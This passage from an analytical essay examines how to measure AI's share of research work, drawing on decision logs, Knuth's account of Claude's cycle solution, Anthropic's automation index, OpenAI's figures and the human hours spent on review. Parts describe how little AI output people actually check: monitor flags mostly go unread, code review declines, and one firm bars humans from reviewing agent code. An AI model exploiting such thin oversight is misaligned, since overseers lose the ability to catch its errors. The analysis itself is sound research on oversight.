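The 70% figure has limitations. The classifier assigned each decision to one party, so it had to credit either Claude or the user with a plan that Claude proposed and the user approved with a "yes", although a four-column table would split it. Anthropic says that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on a majority of sessions, which is not a demanding standard. The study also left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and presumably involves the least human planning. The sessions it did cover were mostly coding rather than research. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, but company-wide figures like this come from rating whole tasks rather than individual decisions.

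### Who influenced whom

A person can choose a goal because of something the AI showed them a minute earlier. Kim and colleagues, who found that models account for 11–26% of goal-shaping, built their method to capture this. It runs in four stages, with a language model as the judge:

1. It splits each message into actions and labels each action as shaping the work, executing it or neither.
2. It lists the requirements for the final product, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan, and records who created, revised or deleted each one.
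3. It judges whether each earlier action influenced a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and gives the pair an influence score.
4. It adds up the scores.

In symbols, the contribution of speaker p to requirement r in role ρ (shaper or executor) is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum covers every action a that p took in that role, and I(a → r) is the influence score. Manual checks on sampled dialogues found the individual judgements over 90% accurate.

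In the study's chat logs, which covered programming, data analysis, writing and planning, models did 96–99% of the execution. In data analysis, models eventually introduced more requirements than users did. Many of the users' requirements followed from something the AI had done. In a sample of 30, the most common trigger, at 60%, was a draft or other output that made the user realise what they wanted. A marker who looks only at who typed a requirement would credit all of these to the user.

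When users give vague instructions, the AI shapes much of the work. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, where one model played the user and another the assistant, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only loose directions. The number of requirements created in a session had essentially no correlation with output quality.

In data analysis, chat models created 47% of the requirements and autonomous agents only 6%, but this comparison may understate the agents' role because agents can make decisions without stating them. In the simulations, forcing the agent to send a message before each action raised its share from 24.5% to 42.9%, because it then announced its plans. If an agent picks a statistical test without mentioning it, a method that looks for stated requirements could easily miss that decision. Whoever marks a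 research log should therefore read the agent's code and commands as well as its messages.

Reading the log also gives better evidence than asking people afterwards. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan a trip with an AI, rate their own contribution, and rate it again after seeing an analysis of their log. On average, participants lowered the rating of their own part in the execution by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One agreed with the output but said they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Some of the drop could be anchoring, since participants saw the method's scores before the second rating.

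Two people can agree on how a student used AI and still disagree on what mark the student deserves. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants read the same student's log and identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave the student 0 and the other kept the original mark of 100.

### A published case with known coaching

Most published claims about AI discoveries come without a usable log. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) is a good exception. In it, the computer scientist Donald Knuth describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks. He quotes the notes Claude kept during the search and explains what his friend Filip Stappers, who ran the session, did to help.

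The problem has m³ points, each labelled with three numbers from 0 to m−1. Three arrows lead out of each point, and each raises a different one of the numbers by 1, with m−1 going back to 0. The task is to find a rule, for every m above 2, that divides all the arrows into three loops that each visit every point exactly once. Stappers had already found separate solutions for each m from 4 to 16, so a general rule very likely existed.

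| Stage | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Knuth posed the problem and Stappers gave it to Claude in Knuth's words | Nothing |
| Design | No mathematical hints recorded | Restated the problem and chose the approach in each of 31 explorations |
| Building and running | Stappers ordered Claude to keep notes, repeated the order and restarted it after errors | Wrote and ran the test programs |
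| Checking | Stappers tested the rule for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth proved it | Tested m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 |
| Writing up | Knuth wrote the paper | Kept the progress notes |

On this evidence, Claude made the mathematical decisions in the search. At exploration 15 it grouped the points by the sum of their three numbers, so that every arrow leads from one group to the next. At exploration 25 it concluded that random search could find individual solutions but never a general rule. At exploration 30 it went back to a solution from exploration 20 and noticed that, within each group, the choice of arrows depended on only one of the numbers. In the next exploration, about an hour after the session began, it found a rule that worked for every odd m it tried.

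Stappers told Claude to update its notes after every test program, and had to remind it after every two or three. Someone labeling the log could reasonably classify these reminders as project management, but they may have mattered more than that. The decisive step was a return to an earlier result, which may have been possible only because Claude had written that result down. Some search results were lost in the restarts. The notes don't show whether Claude would have succeeded without the reminders.

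Claude's notes aren't a full log either, since they contain only what Claude recorded, and Knuth chose which passages to quote. His account is still fairly convincing because it includes the failures. After Claude succeeded with odd m, Stappers asked it to continue with even m, but it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its programs correctly.

### One short hint

In the invented project, the third hint (combine two earlier ideas) is one decision out of ten, and would be one out of hundreds in a full log. Counting decisions gives it the same weight as the choice of how to load the data. One solution is to trace back from the result and count only the decisions it depends on. Attempt 40 depends on decisions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. This excludes the learning-rate work, the faulty data loader and the decisions made after the attempt succeeded. The researchers proposed five of the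 original ten decisions but four of the remaining five.

That describes the hint more fairly, although the agent came up with both ideas in the combination, including "short texts first". Tracing back still doesn't show whether the agent needed the hint.

A hint can look more important than it was. When Stappers returned to the even case for about four hours, he suggested a particular solver from Google's OR-Tools, a free software toolkit, and Claude could then find solutions for individual values of m within seconds. The session didn't produce a general rule for even m, though someone skimming the log would probably mark the solver suggestion as the breakthrough. Other people found the rule working with other models. Stappers complained that Claude had spent the last part of the session mostly speeding up the search instead of looking for a construction.

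The physicist Matthew Schwartz describes a short remark that did change the outcome. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, he used Claude to produce 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months and found that its results were often technically correct but unremarkable. An ecologist predicted that people would shrug at one of the findings, and worked with him to build a better model from it. Rejecting the finding and redirecting the work would be only two marks in a table, but they are arguably why the final model was worth having.

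### Two hundred messages reading "continue"

Counting messages, or how often a person was involved, can overstate how closely a person supervised the work. If a person sends an agent the word "continue" 200 times, half the messages in the log are human, but none of those messages proposes or corrects anything. The decision table therefore gives a more accurate picture of what the person contributed.

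The "chose" column is the difficult one. If the person read each result and would have stopped a bad one, their 200 messages to go on were 200 choices. If they pressed a key without reading, they made none. The log is the same in both cases, apart from the timing. A reply two seconds after 3,000 words of output can't have followed a careful reading, but a reply an hour later doesn't prove there was one. It also helps to check whether the person ever said no. A sensible rule is to mark these messages "accepted without comment" and not count them as choices.

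A long approval can be as empty as a short one. Schwartz admits that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with it in unfamiliar ones. So the marker should also ask whether the user knew enough to disagree.

Similarly, a repeated instruction should count as one decision. Stappers may have sent a dozen reminders about the notes, but they all enforced the same decision, so the table should give them one row and include the number of repeats.

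### Decisions that never reached the log

Gaps in the log mostly make the human share look too small, because people often make the most important choices before opening the AI tool or in conversation with colleagues. In the invented project, the log would contain the goal but none of the alternatives the researchers rejected, and probably nothing about the decision to report attempt 40 alone. Schwartz's ecologist spoke to Schwartz rather than to the AI, so the log may contain only the instruction Schwartz typed next.

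Gaps in the log can also make the AI's share look too small. The mathematician Maximilian Reitbauer told Knuth that he found the proof of a simpler rule for odd m by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each model's log, the other model's ideas would appear as messages from Reitbauer, so a marker with only one log would credit them to him. Amin and colleagues raised this problem of AI-written prompts.

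A log can also be incomplete when a project is split over several sessions. Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that a certain program solves the problem for every even m from 8 upwards. It wrote a 14-page proof that Ho says he didn't edit, and he published the record of the whole interaction. His prompt supplied the statement to prove and a link to Knuth's paper. But the program came from earlier work with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Ho had already tested it on every even m from 8 to 200, so the published record covers all of the proof but only the last part of the discovery.

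Researchers can best fill gaps in the log by keeping a dated list of decisions as they go, including those made in meetings, with other AI tools and in earlier sessions. Because they have an interest in how the list reads, the table should separately mark any decisions known only from their account and not checkable in the log.

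## Rating how much of an organisation's research is automated

Marking decisions one by one works for a single log, but an AI company carries out thousands of research tasks a month, so companies rate whole tasks instead. A yes-or-no rating, such as the AI developer's figure of 96.5% of research tasks involving AI, doesn't show how much of each task the AI did. A better measure needs a list of the tasks that make up the research and a scale for how much of each task the AI does.

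### Epoch AI's list and scale

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, supplied both in June 2026. Its paper *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but its tasks are too broad for rating how much of an organisation's research is automated. For example, one task listed for computer research scientists amounts to solving problems that involve computers.

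Epoch AI's own list has over 60 tasks, in six phases:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training and tests, the hardware, and the service that customers use.
- Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Each phase has subdivisions. "Run", for example, separates watching a training run for problems from keeping a large cluster of processors healthy. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It made finer splits among tasks that call for research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

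The scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 the AI adds nothing, at level 1 it is occasionally handy for looking things up, and at level 2 it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives and fully reviews. The top three levels matter most here:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 3, Collaborates | Large chunks, "under close human direction" | "Still makes calls and stitches things together" |
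| 4, Leads | Most of the task, "end to end from a high-level ask" | "Supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5, Autonomous | The whole task, end to end | "Little or no human involvement" |

At level 4, "leads" means that the AI does most of the work of reaching a goal somebody gives it. The AI doesn't set the direction of the research.

The line between levels 3 and 4 is also hard to draw. The invented project sounds like level 4, because the agent wrote 40 methods and ran all the training from one request, while the researchers corrected its course and approved the result. But the third hint was to combine two earlier ideas, and one could fairly call that stitching things together, which is level 3. Rating each task separately helps a bit, since writing the code is clearly level 4 and choosing the goal is level 0, but the search for a better method could still be rated 3 or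 4. Epoch AI's team used their own judgement to give each task a first rating, and they call the exercise quite subjective.

### How Anthropic built its index

In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic applied the scale to its own research. It built what it calls the Anthropic R&D Automation Index in five steps:

1. In each week of July 2026 it sampled 20% of the relevant staff.
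2. It extracted about 15,000 tasks from their messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, and from internal documents.
3. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories and froze the list, so that ratings for different months use the same categories.
4. A Claude agent gathered evidence on how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it the AI did.
5. A separate Claude agent read the evidence and assigned a level.

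The 542 categories are nested. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), 378 of them are at the finest level of detail.

For August 2026, the index put 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, which includes the 26%, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Level 3, where a person closely directs the AI, was therefore still by far the most common. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so most of the increase came after that.

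Nothing reached level 5, but Anthropic seems to interpret that level more strictly than Epoch AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's level 5 as work without a human in the loop, where the AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution. Epoch AI allows "little" human involvement. If someone glanced at the result before using it, the task might count as level 5 for Epoch AI but level 4 for Anthropic.

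### How well the ratings agree

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. The ratings matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of staff gave the same rating only 35% of the time.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Suppose that Claude and the staff both put 64% of tasks at level 3, 26% at level 4 and 10% at level 2, which is roughly what the index shows, but handed out the levels at random. They would then pick the same level about half the time:

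0.64² + 0.26² + 0.10² ≈ 0.49

A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement gets from chance (0) towards perfection (1):

κ = (0.59 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.2

That is low, though it depends on the assumed shares, and the tasks in the comparison may have had a different mix. If the staff had spread their ratings evenly over the three levels, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be nearly 0.4, better but still not good.

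The 97% agreement within one level is even less informative, because ratings drawn at random from the first set of shares would agree that closely about 95% of the time. Two ratings differ by more than one level only when one is a 2 and the other a 4, which happens by chance 2 × 0.26 × 0.10 ≈ 5% of the time.

Claude agreed with the staff more often than the staff agreed with each other, but this alone doesn't show that Claude rated the tasks well, because a rater can achieve the same result by always choosing the middle level. Suppose that for every task 20% of staff would choose level 2, 60% would choose level 3 and 20% would choose level 4. A rater that always answered "3" would match a randomly chosen member of staff 60% of the time, while two members of staff would match each other only 44% of the time (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2²).

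The reported 35% agreement between pairs of staff is hard to reconcile with the 59% agreement between Claude and staff. If Claude matches staff that often and is nearly always within one level, pairs of staff should agree at least about 42% of the time. The two percentages probably come from somewhat different comparisons, such as Claude against an averaged staff rating, or from a small sample.

The total can be right even if agreement on single tasks is low. If Claude rates some level 3 tasks as 4 and an equal number of level 4 tasks as 3, the errors cancel. The total is wrong if Claude makes more errors in one direction than the other. For example, if the true shares were 71% at level 3 and 19% at level 4, and Claude rated one in ten of the level 3 tasks as 4, the index would show 26% at level 4 instead of 19%.

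### A model grading its own kind

There is reason to suspect such a lean because Claude both gathers the evidence about its own work and assigns the level. Using separate agents for the two steps stops the second from simply defending the first one's conclusions, but both could still have the same blind spots. Some of the evidence may also be Claude's own account of its work, since agents now take part in Anthropic's Slack conversations. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

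The February figure, less than 1% at level 4, is some evidence against a large fixed bias. If Claude always rated one in ten level 3 tasks too high, the figure would have been several per cent, assuming that a good part of the work was already at level 3 by then. So the rise is more believable than the exact figures, unless the bias grew, for instance because people wrote more enthusiastically about agents in August than in February.

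A real rise of 25 points can still come from a modest change. If most tasks were just below the line in February, a slightly better model could have moved a quarter of all tasks over it in a few months. The index would rise by the same amount if a quarter of the tasks had gone from barely assisted to almost automatic.

### Weights and frozen categories

Turning levels into a share of "the work" requires a weight for each category, and the choice of weights can change the answer completely. Here is an invented research group with four kinds of task:

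| Category | Level | Tasks per week | Staff hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 4 | 60 | 30 |
| Watching training runs | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Writing experiment code | 3 | 15 | 50 |
| Choosing the next experiment | 2 | 5 | 100 |

The AI leads 50% of the categories, 80% of the tasks and 25% of the work measured in staff hours. Weighting by staff hours makes automated work count for less and less, because people spend less time on a task once AI takes it over. Counting tasks makes it count for more, because people ask for more of whatever has become easy to get done.

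Any method that starts from Slack and documents misses work that isn't recorded there. This probably affects the "decide" phase most, since people often settle what to work on in spoken conversation.

Freezing the categories makes it easier to compare months. If Anthropic drew up a new list every month, nobody could tell whether the share had risen because AI was doing more of the same work or because the list had changed. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a series that goes back to August 2025. Since the categories come from July 2026, Anthropic must have rated the earlier months retrospectively.

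Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. By July 2026 staff had presumably shifted towards work that agents do well, so a list from that month would contain more of it than a list from February, and the rise would look somewhat steeper.

A frozen list will also miss new kinds of work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe employees turning to "meta-work", which means building tools to see what their agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. If meta-work grows, people will be doing research work that the July categories may barely cover, and the index will overstate the share of all research work that AI leads. The list can also include work that stops being necessary. Epoch AI's example is a memo summarising key takeaways, which AI systems may not need if they can share findings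 with each other another way.

### What OpenAI counted instead

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's six phases but not its scale. OpenAI took the tokens its coding agents produced (the word fragments that models read and write) and sorted them by kind of work. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of runs then grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

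Token shares measure how the agents divide their output, not how much of each phase they do. Planning would still be a small fraction of the tokens if agents made all of OpenAI's plans, because a decision to drop a project takes one line and a program takes thousands. The third hint in the invented project was perhaps a dozen words long. A large volume of code from agents also doesn't show how much code people wrote.

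OpenAI also compared agent and human working time. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, total agent time had been lower than human time. The ratio measures activity, so an agent that spends a night on failed attempts presumably adds as much to it as one that finds something useful.

Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents' hours at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. Their figure covers the company's employees, while OpenAI's covers its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated as OpenAI.

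OpenAI's most useful figure for attribution is how often people intervened in its agents' work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours.

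This is better evidence than token counts because it records whether the agent completed the task without help. But it treats all interventions as equal, as a count of messages in a log does. It also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and these may well include the most open-ended research. Even when nobody intervened, a person still chose the task and decided what to do with the result, so many of those tasks would probably be at level 4 rather than 5.

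OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figure suggests that the system still needs a lot of help with tasks that take less than a day.

Other evidence suggests that researchers are asking colleagues for help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is harder to inflate than a count of tokens because it reflects researchers' own choices about where to get help. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record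 in August, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown a lot too.

### What neither company's figures can show

Both companies chose their own measures, and outsiders have little to compare them with. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own staff.

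In an early example of outside review, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's conclusion that human researchers remain in control and that AI speeds up the work mainly by acting as their research assistant. That fits an index with most of the work at level 3. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

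Outsiders can't fully check METR's review either. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot and made the review harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

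Even an accurate index would describe how people and AI worked in a given month, not what the AI could have done without the people. A task may be at level 3 because the AI fails without close direction, or because a cautious manager insists on it. Company rules can also change the numbers when the AI's ability hasn't changed. In July, after a security incident, OpenAI shut down the software service it used for training, then restored it with tight restrictions. The computing power it spent on reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. 凤凰网 reports that a coordinated slowdown of AI development would probably change Anthropic's figures.

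For the same reason, nobody can calculate a speed-up from the 26% without knowing how much the remaining human work slows everything else down. Two companies could each have a quarter of their research at level 4, but people at one might approve results that are nearly always right while people at the other catch a fatal error every week. Removing these people would make little difference to the first company but would ruin the second.

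Level 4 also assumes that the person actually supervises. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. The company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Its automated safety monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than scientific mistakes, but these figures suggest how little of the agents' work people read. If a researcher approves a result after skimming a summary, the records will probably show a level 4 task with a human supervisor, though it may have been closer to level 5, depending on how long the researcher spent looking.

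## Counting the human hours of supervision, review and verification

Counting hours shows whether the person who approved a result spent ten minutes on it or two days. It also shows how much human time the AI's help required, which decision tables and automation levels do not.

We count hours to estimate how much human work went into a result and compare it with the work needed without the AI. Like a count of decisions, a count of hours doesn't show whose contribution mattered most.

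### What belongs in the account

Most people will remember the time they spent writing instructions and reading the answer. It's easier to forget the attempts that went nowhere and the tools that somebody built beforehand. A full account for the invented project, with invented hours, could look like this:

| Entry | What the researchers did | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Agreed on the goal and wrote the task and the rules | 8 |
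| Monitoring | Read short summaries of 40 attempts | 5 |
| Correcting | Worked out and sent three hints | 2 |
| Verifying | Spent two days, both of them, on the winning method | 32 |
| Repairing | Cleaned up the code so that colleagues could use it | 6 |
| Writing up | Edited the agent's draft | 10 |
| Failed attempts | Started an earlier run on the same problem and gave it up | 9 |
| Tools and tests | Built the scoring test (a fifth of 40 hours) | 8 |
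| Total | | 80 |

The three hints took 2 hours out of 80. Verification time, the hours spent finding out whether the AI's output is correct, took 32.

Time spent reading about the 39 attempts that fell short already counts as monitoring, so the "failed attempts" entry covers only the abandoned run. Leaving that run out would make the AI look more efficient than it was.

The hours spent on the scoring test are harder to allocate. The researchers count a fifth of the 40 hours toward this project because five projects have used the test. If no other project had used it, the total would be 112 hours instead of 80. It's safer to divide a tool's hours by the number of projects that have used it than by the number people hope will use it.

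The total also needs a baseline, which is the time the same people would have needed to do the work by hand. Work that people would not have done without AI has no such baseline. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. The AI did not save the years a person would have needed for such work, because nobody would have spent them. The hours people spend supervising it are additional human work, however useful the result.

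### When handing over a task saves time

Suppose a task takes 8 hours by hand. Specifying it for an AI and checking the answer takes 2 hours, and the AI succeeds 40% of the time. When it fails, the person does the task by hand. The person always spends the 2 hours, and 60% of the time spends another 8:

2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 hours

Across all the tasks, the average saving is 1.2 hours out of 8, or 15%, which makes the work about 1.18 times as fast. Counting only the successful attempts would give 2 hours instead of 8, or four times as fast.

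In general, if the task takes H hours by hand, specifying and checking take c hours and the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H only if p is greater than c/H. In the example, the break-even success rate is 2/8, or 25%. Below that, using the AI takes more time than it saves, even though it sometimes works.

Engineers seem to apply this rule informally. One told Anthropic's interviewers that Claude was excellent for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", that is, when c/H is small. Another would probably not bother using Claude for a task that takes under ten minutes.

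Success rates can quickly rise past the break-even point. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. With the hours in the example, that rise would cut the expected time from 7.9 hours, which is hardly a saving, to 3.9 hours. These rates are rough, since a Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded without corrections. Even an AI that never failed would leave the 2 hours of specifying and checking, so the saving could not exceed 75%.

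The person could also retry instead of doing the task by hand. If every attempt had a 40% chance of success, this would take 2/0.4 = 5 hours on average. But tasks the AI has already failed once are probably harder than average, and another full attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 25%.

Many failed attempts are partly usable, which changes the calculation. If repairing a failed attempt takes 3 hours, handing over the task saves time even if every attempt needs repair, because 2 + 3 is less than 8. If repair takes 12 hours, the expected time is 9.2 hours, and the person would have spent less time working alone. Some of Anthropic's staff reported spending significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, which they generally blamed on debugging, cleanup and the effort of understanding code they hadn't written.

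### Errors that nobody catches

These figures assume that the check catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the person redoes 48% of tasks instead of 60%, and the expected time falls to 5.84 hours because failures in 12% of tasks go undetected.

The person accepts a right answer from the AI in 40% of tasks and a wrong one in 12%. They therefore accept 52% of the AI's answers, and 23% of those accepted answers are wrong.

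An honest account has to include the later cost of these errors. If q is the share of failures that the check catches and L is the number of hours that each missed one eventually costs, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × [q × H + (1 − q) × L]

If a missed error costs 40 hours, perhaps because colleagues built on the result, the expected time is 10.64 hours. That is a third more than doing the task by hand, and the break-even success rate rises from 25% to 58%. An extra hour of checking that raised q to 95% would bring the expected time down to 8.76 hours, so it would be worth spending, but the person would still be better off without the AI. (If people also make mistakes by hand, those need the same treatment.)

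The saving may therefore depend mostly on L, the quantity people know least about. A missed error in a throwaway script does almost no harm, while one in the scoring test could invalidate months of experiments.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate and how carefully to check. If the AI is less reliable than the worker, delegating without checking can lower the overall success rate. The worker may still rationally do it, because in the model they weigh success against their own effort. Some of the hours saved then become work for whoever finds the errors.

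Using a program as the checker saves hours but raises the same problem. In an experiment with difficult questions in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an automated verifier scored AI answers, and those above a threshold were released. With a threshold of 0.90, 13.46% of the released answers were wrong. A second round of revision nearly doubled the share of questions the AI could answer without an expert, from 31.71% to 62.87%, but the error rate rose to 14.44%.

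Releasing only answers with a perfect score cut the error rate to 1.48%, but 800 expert evaluations were not enough evidence to approve any release rule under a strict 5% limit on errors. The time experts spend finding out how far to trust a checker is easy to overlook and belongs under "tools and tests".

### How to measure the hours

There are four common ways to measure working time, and each has a bias:

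| Method | Advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Time sheets | Can include meetings and thinking | People round the figures, fill them in late and guess how to split mixed work |
| Screen recording | Shows minute by minute what was on the screen | Misses work away from the screen and can count an open window as attention |
| Timestamps | Already exist for messages and code changes | Show when somebody saved or sent something, not how long it took |
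| Recall | Quick, and possible after the project has ended | Depends on memory and on what people would like to be true |

AI use can distort timestamps, which look like the most objective record of working time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers at a software company were working longer after they took up AI tools. The number of days on which a developer showed activity rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month. But people who produce more code changes leave more timestamps, so a working day that would once have left no trace may now count as active. The researchers therefore treat the increase as an upper bound on the added working time.

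Timestamps have the opposite fault for reviewing, because somebody can read code for an hour and leave one timestamp at the end.

Recall is probably the weakest method. Anthropic points out that its 2025 survey wasn't anonymous, so staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits, and that respondents had to remember how they worked 12 months earlier. People with strong views on Claude may also have been more likely to respond. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like these.

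For a single project, the best compromise is probably a short note of the time spent, written at the end of each working session and checked against the timestamps in the log. If the log shows 200 AI replies on a day when the time sheet lists half an hour of monitoring, either the time sheet is wrong or people read little of what the AI wrote.

### Whose hours, and for how many agents

An expert's hour is not equal to a novice's. Suppose a junior researcher could do the 8-hour task by hand, but only a senior colleague who costs three times as much can check the AI's version. The 2 hours of specifying and checking then cost as much as 6 junior hours, and the break-even success rate rises from 25% to 75%. At a 40% success rate, giving the task to the AI saves hours on average but costs as much as 10.8 junior hours instead of 8.

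Pay is only a rough basis for comparing hours worked by people with different levels of experience. If only one available person can judge a result, an hour of their time may be worth much more than they are paid for it. Listing the hours separately by level of experience is better than publishing a single total.

Experience also affects how many errors a check catches. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", because only somebody with experience would have seen the problem. A novice might have spent the same time on it and approved it. Staff also described a "paradox of supervision", in which checking Claude's code requires skills that people may lose if they stop writing code themselves. An hour of review could therefore catch fewer errors in a few years than it does now.

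Someone who supervises four agents at once for 6 hours, each on a separate project, has worked 6 hours, not 24. The account should divide those 6 hours among the projects, so that nobody's entries add up to more than their working day. Time when the agents are running and the person is doing something else doesn't count.

One person can supervise only a limited number of agents. If each hour of an agent's work needs 15 minutes of attention, one person can keep up with four agents. With eight, each agent gets half the attention it needs. The recorded human hours per agent would then halve, just as they would if the agents had improved and needed half as much supervision. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the checking got worse.

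### What happened to review when output doubled

The company in He and colleagues' study illustrates this problem. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

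The company reached its target after ten months, when pull requests per active developer had risen from an early-2025 baseline of 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months for colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

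The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more people writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
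| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment, so most of the additional human reviewing left no evidence of thought. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. That is elapsed time, so some of it may be waiting rather than work.

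The reduced review did not obviously cause harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, these measures miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be hard to maintain, so L could still be large.

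The company had too few reviewers and dealt with this by letting some work bypass them, so the fall from 89% to 68% doesn't measure how much less supervision AI-written code needs. The "2.09 times" figure doesn't account for the downsides of that decision.

Open-source AI research shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use got a formal review from someone other than the author, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before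 agentic tools were in use.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers described fatigue that can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help them review found it useful but had no less difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code. A count of its human review hours would be zero, regardless of how reliable the agents are.

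### Review as Anthropic's bottleneck

Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code. It explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If people still do a share r of the work at the old speed, and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (r + (1 − r)/k)

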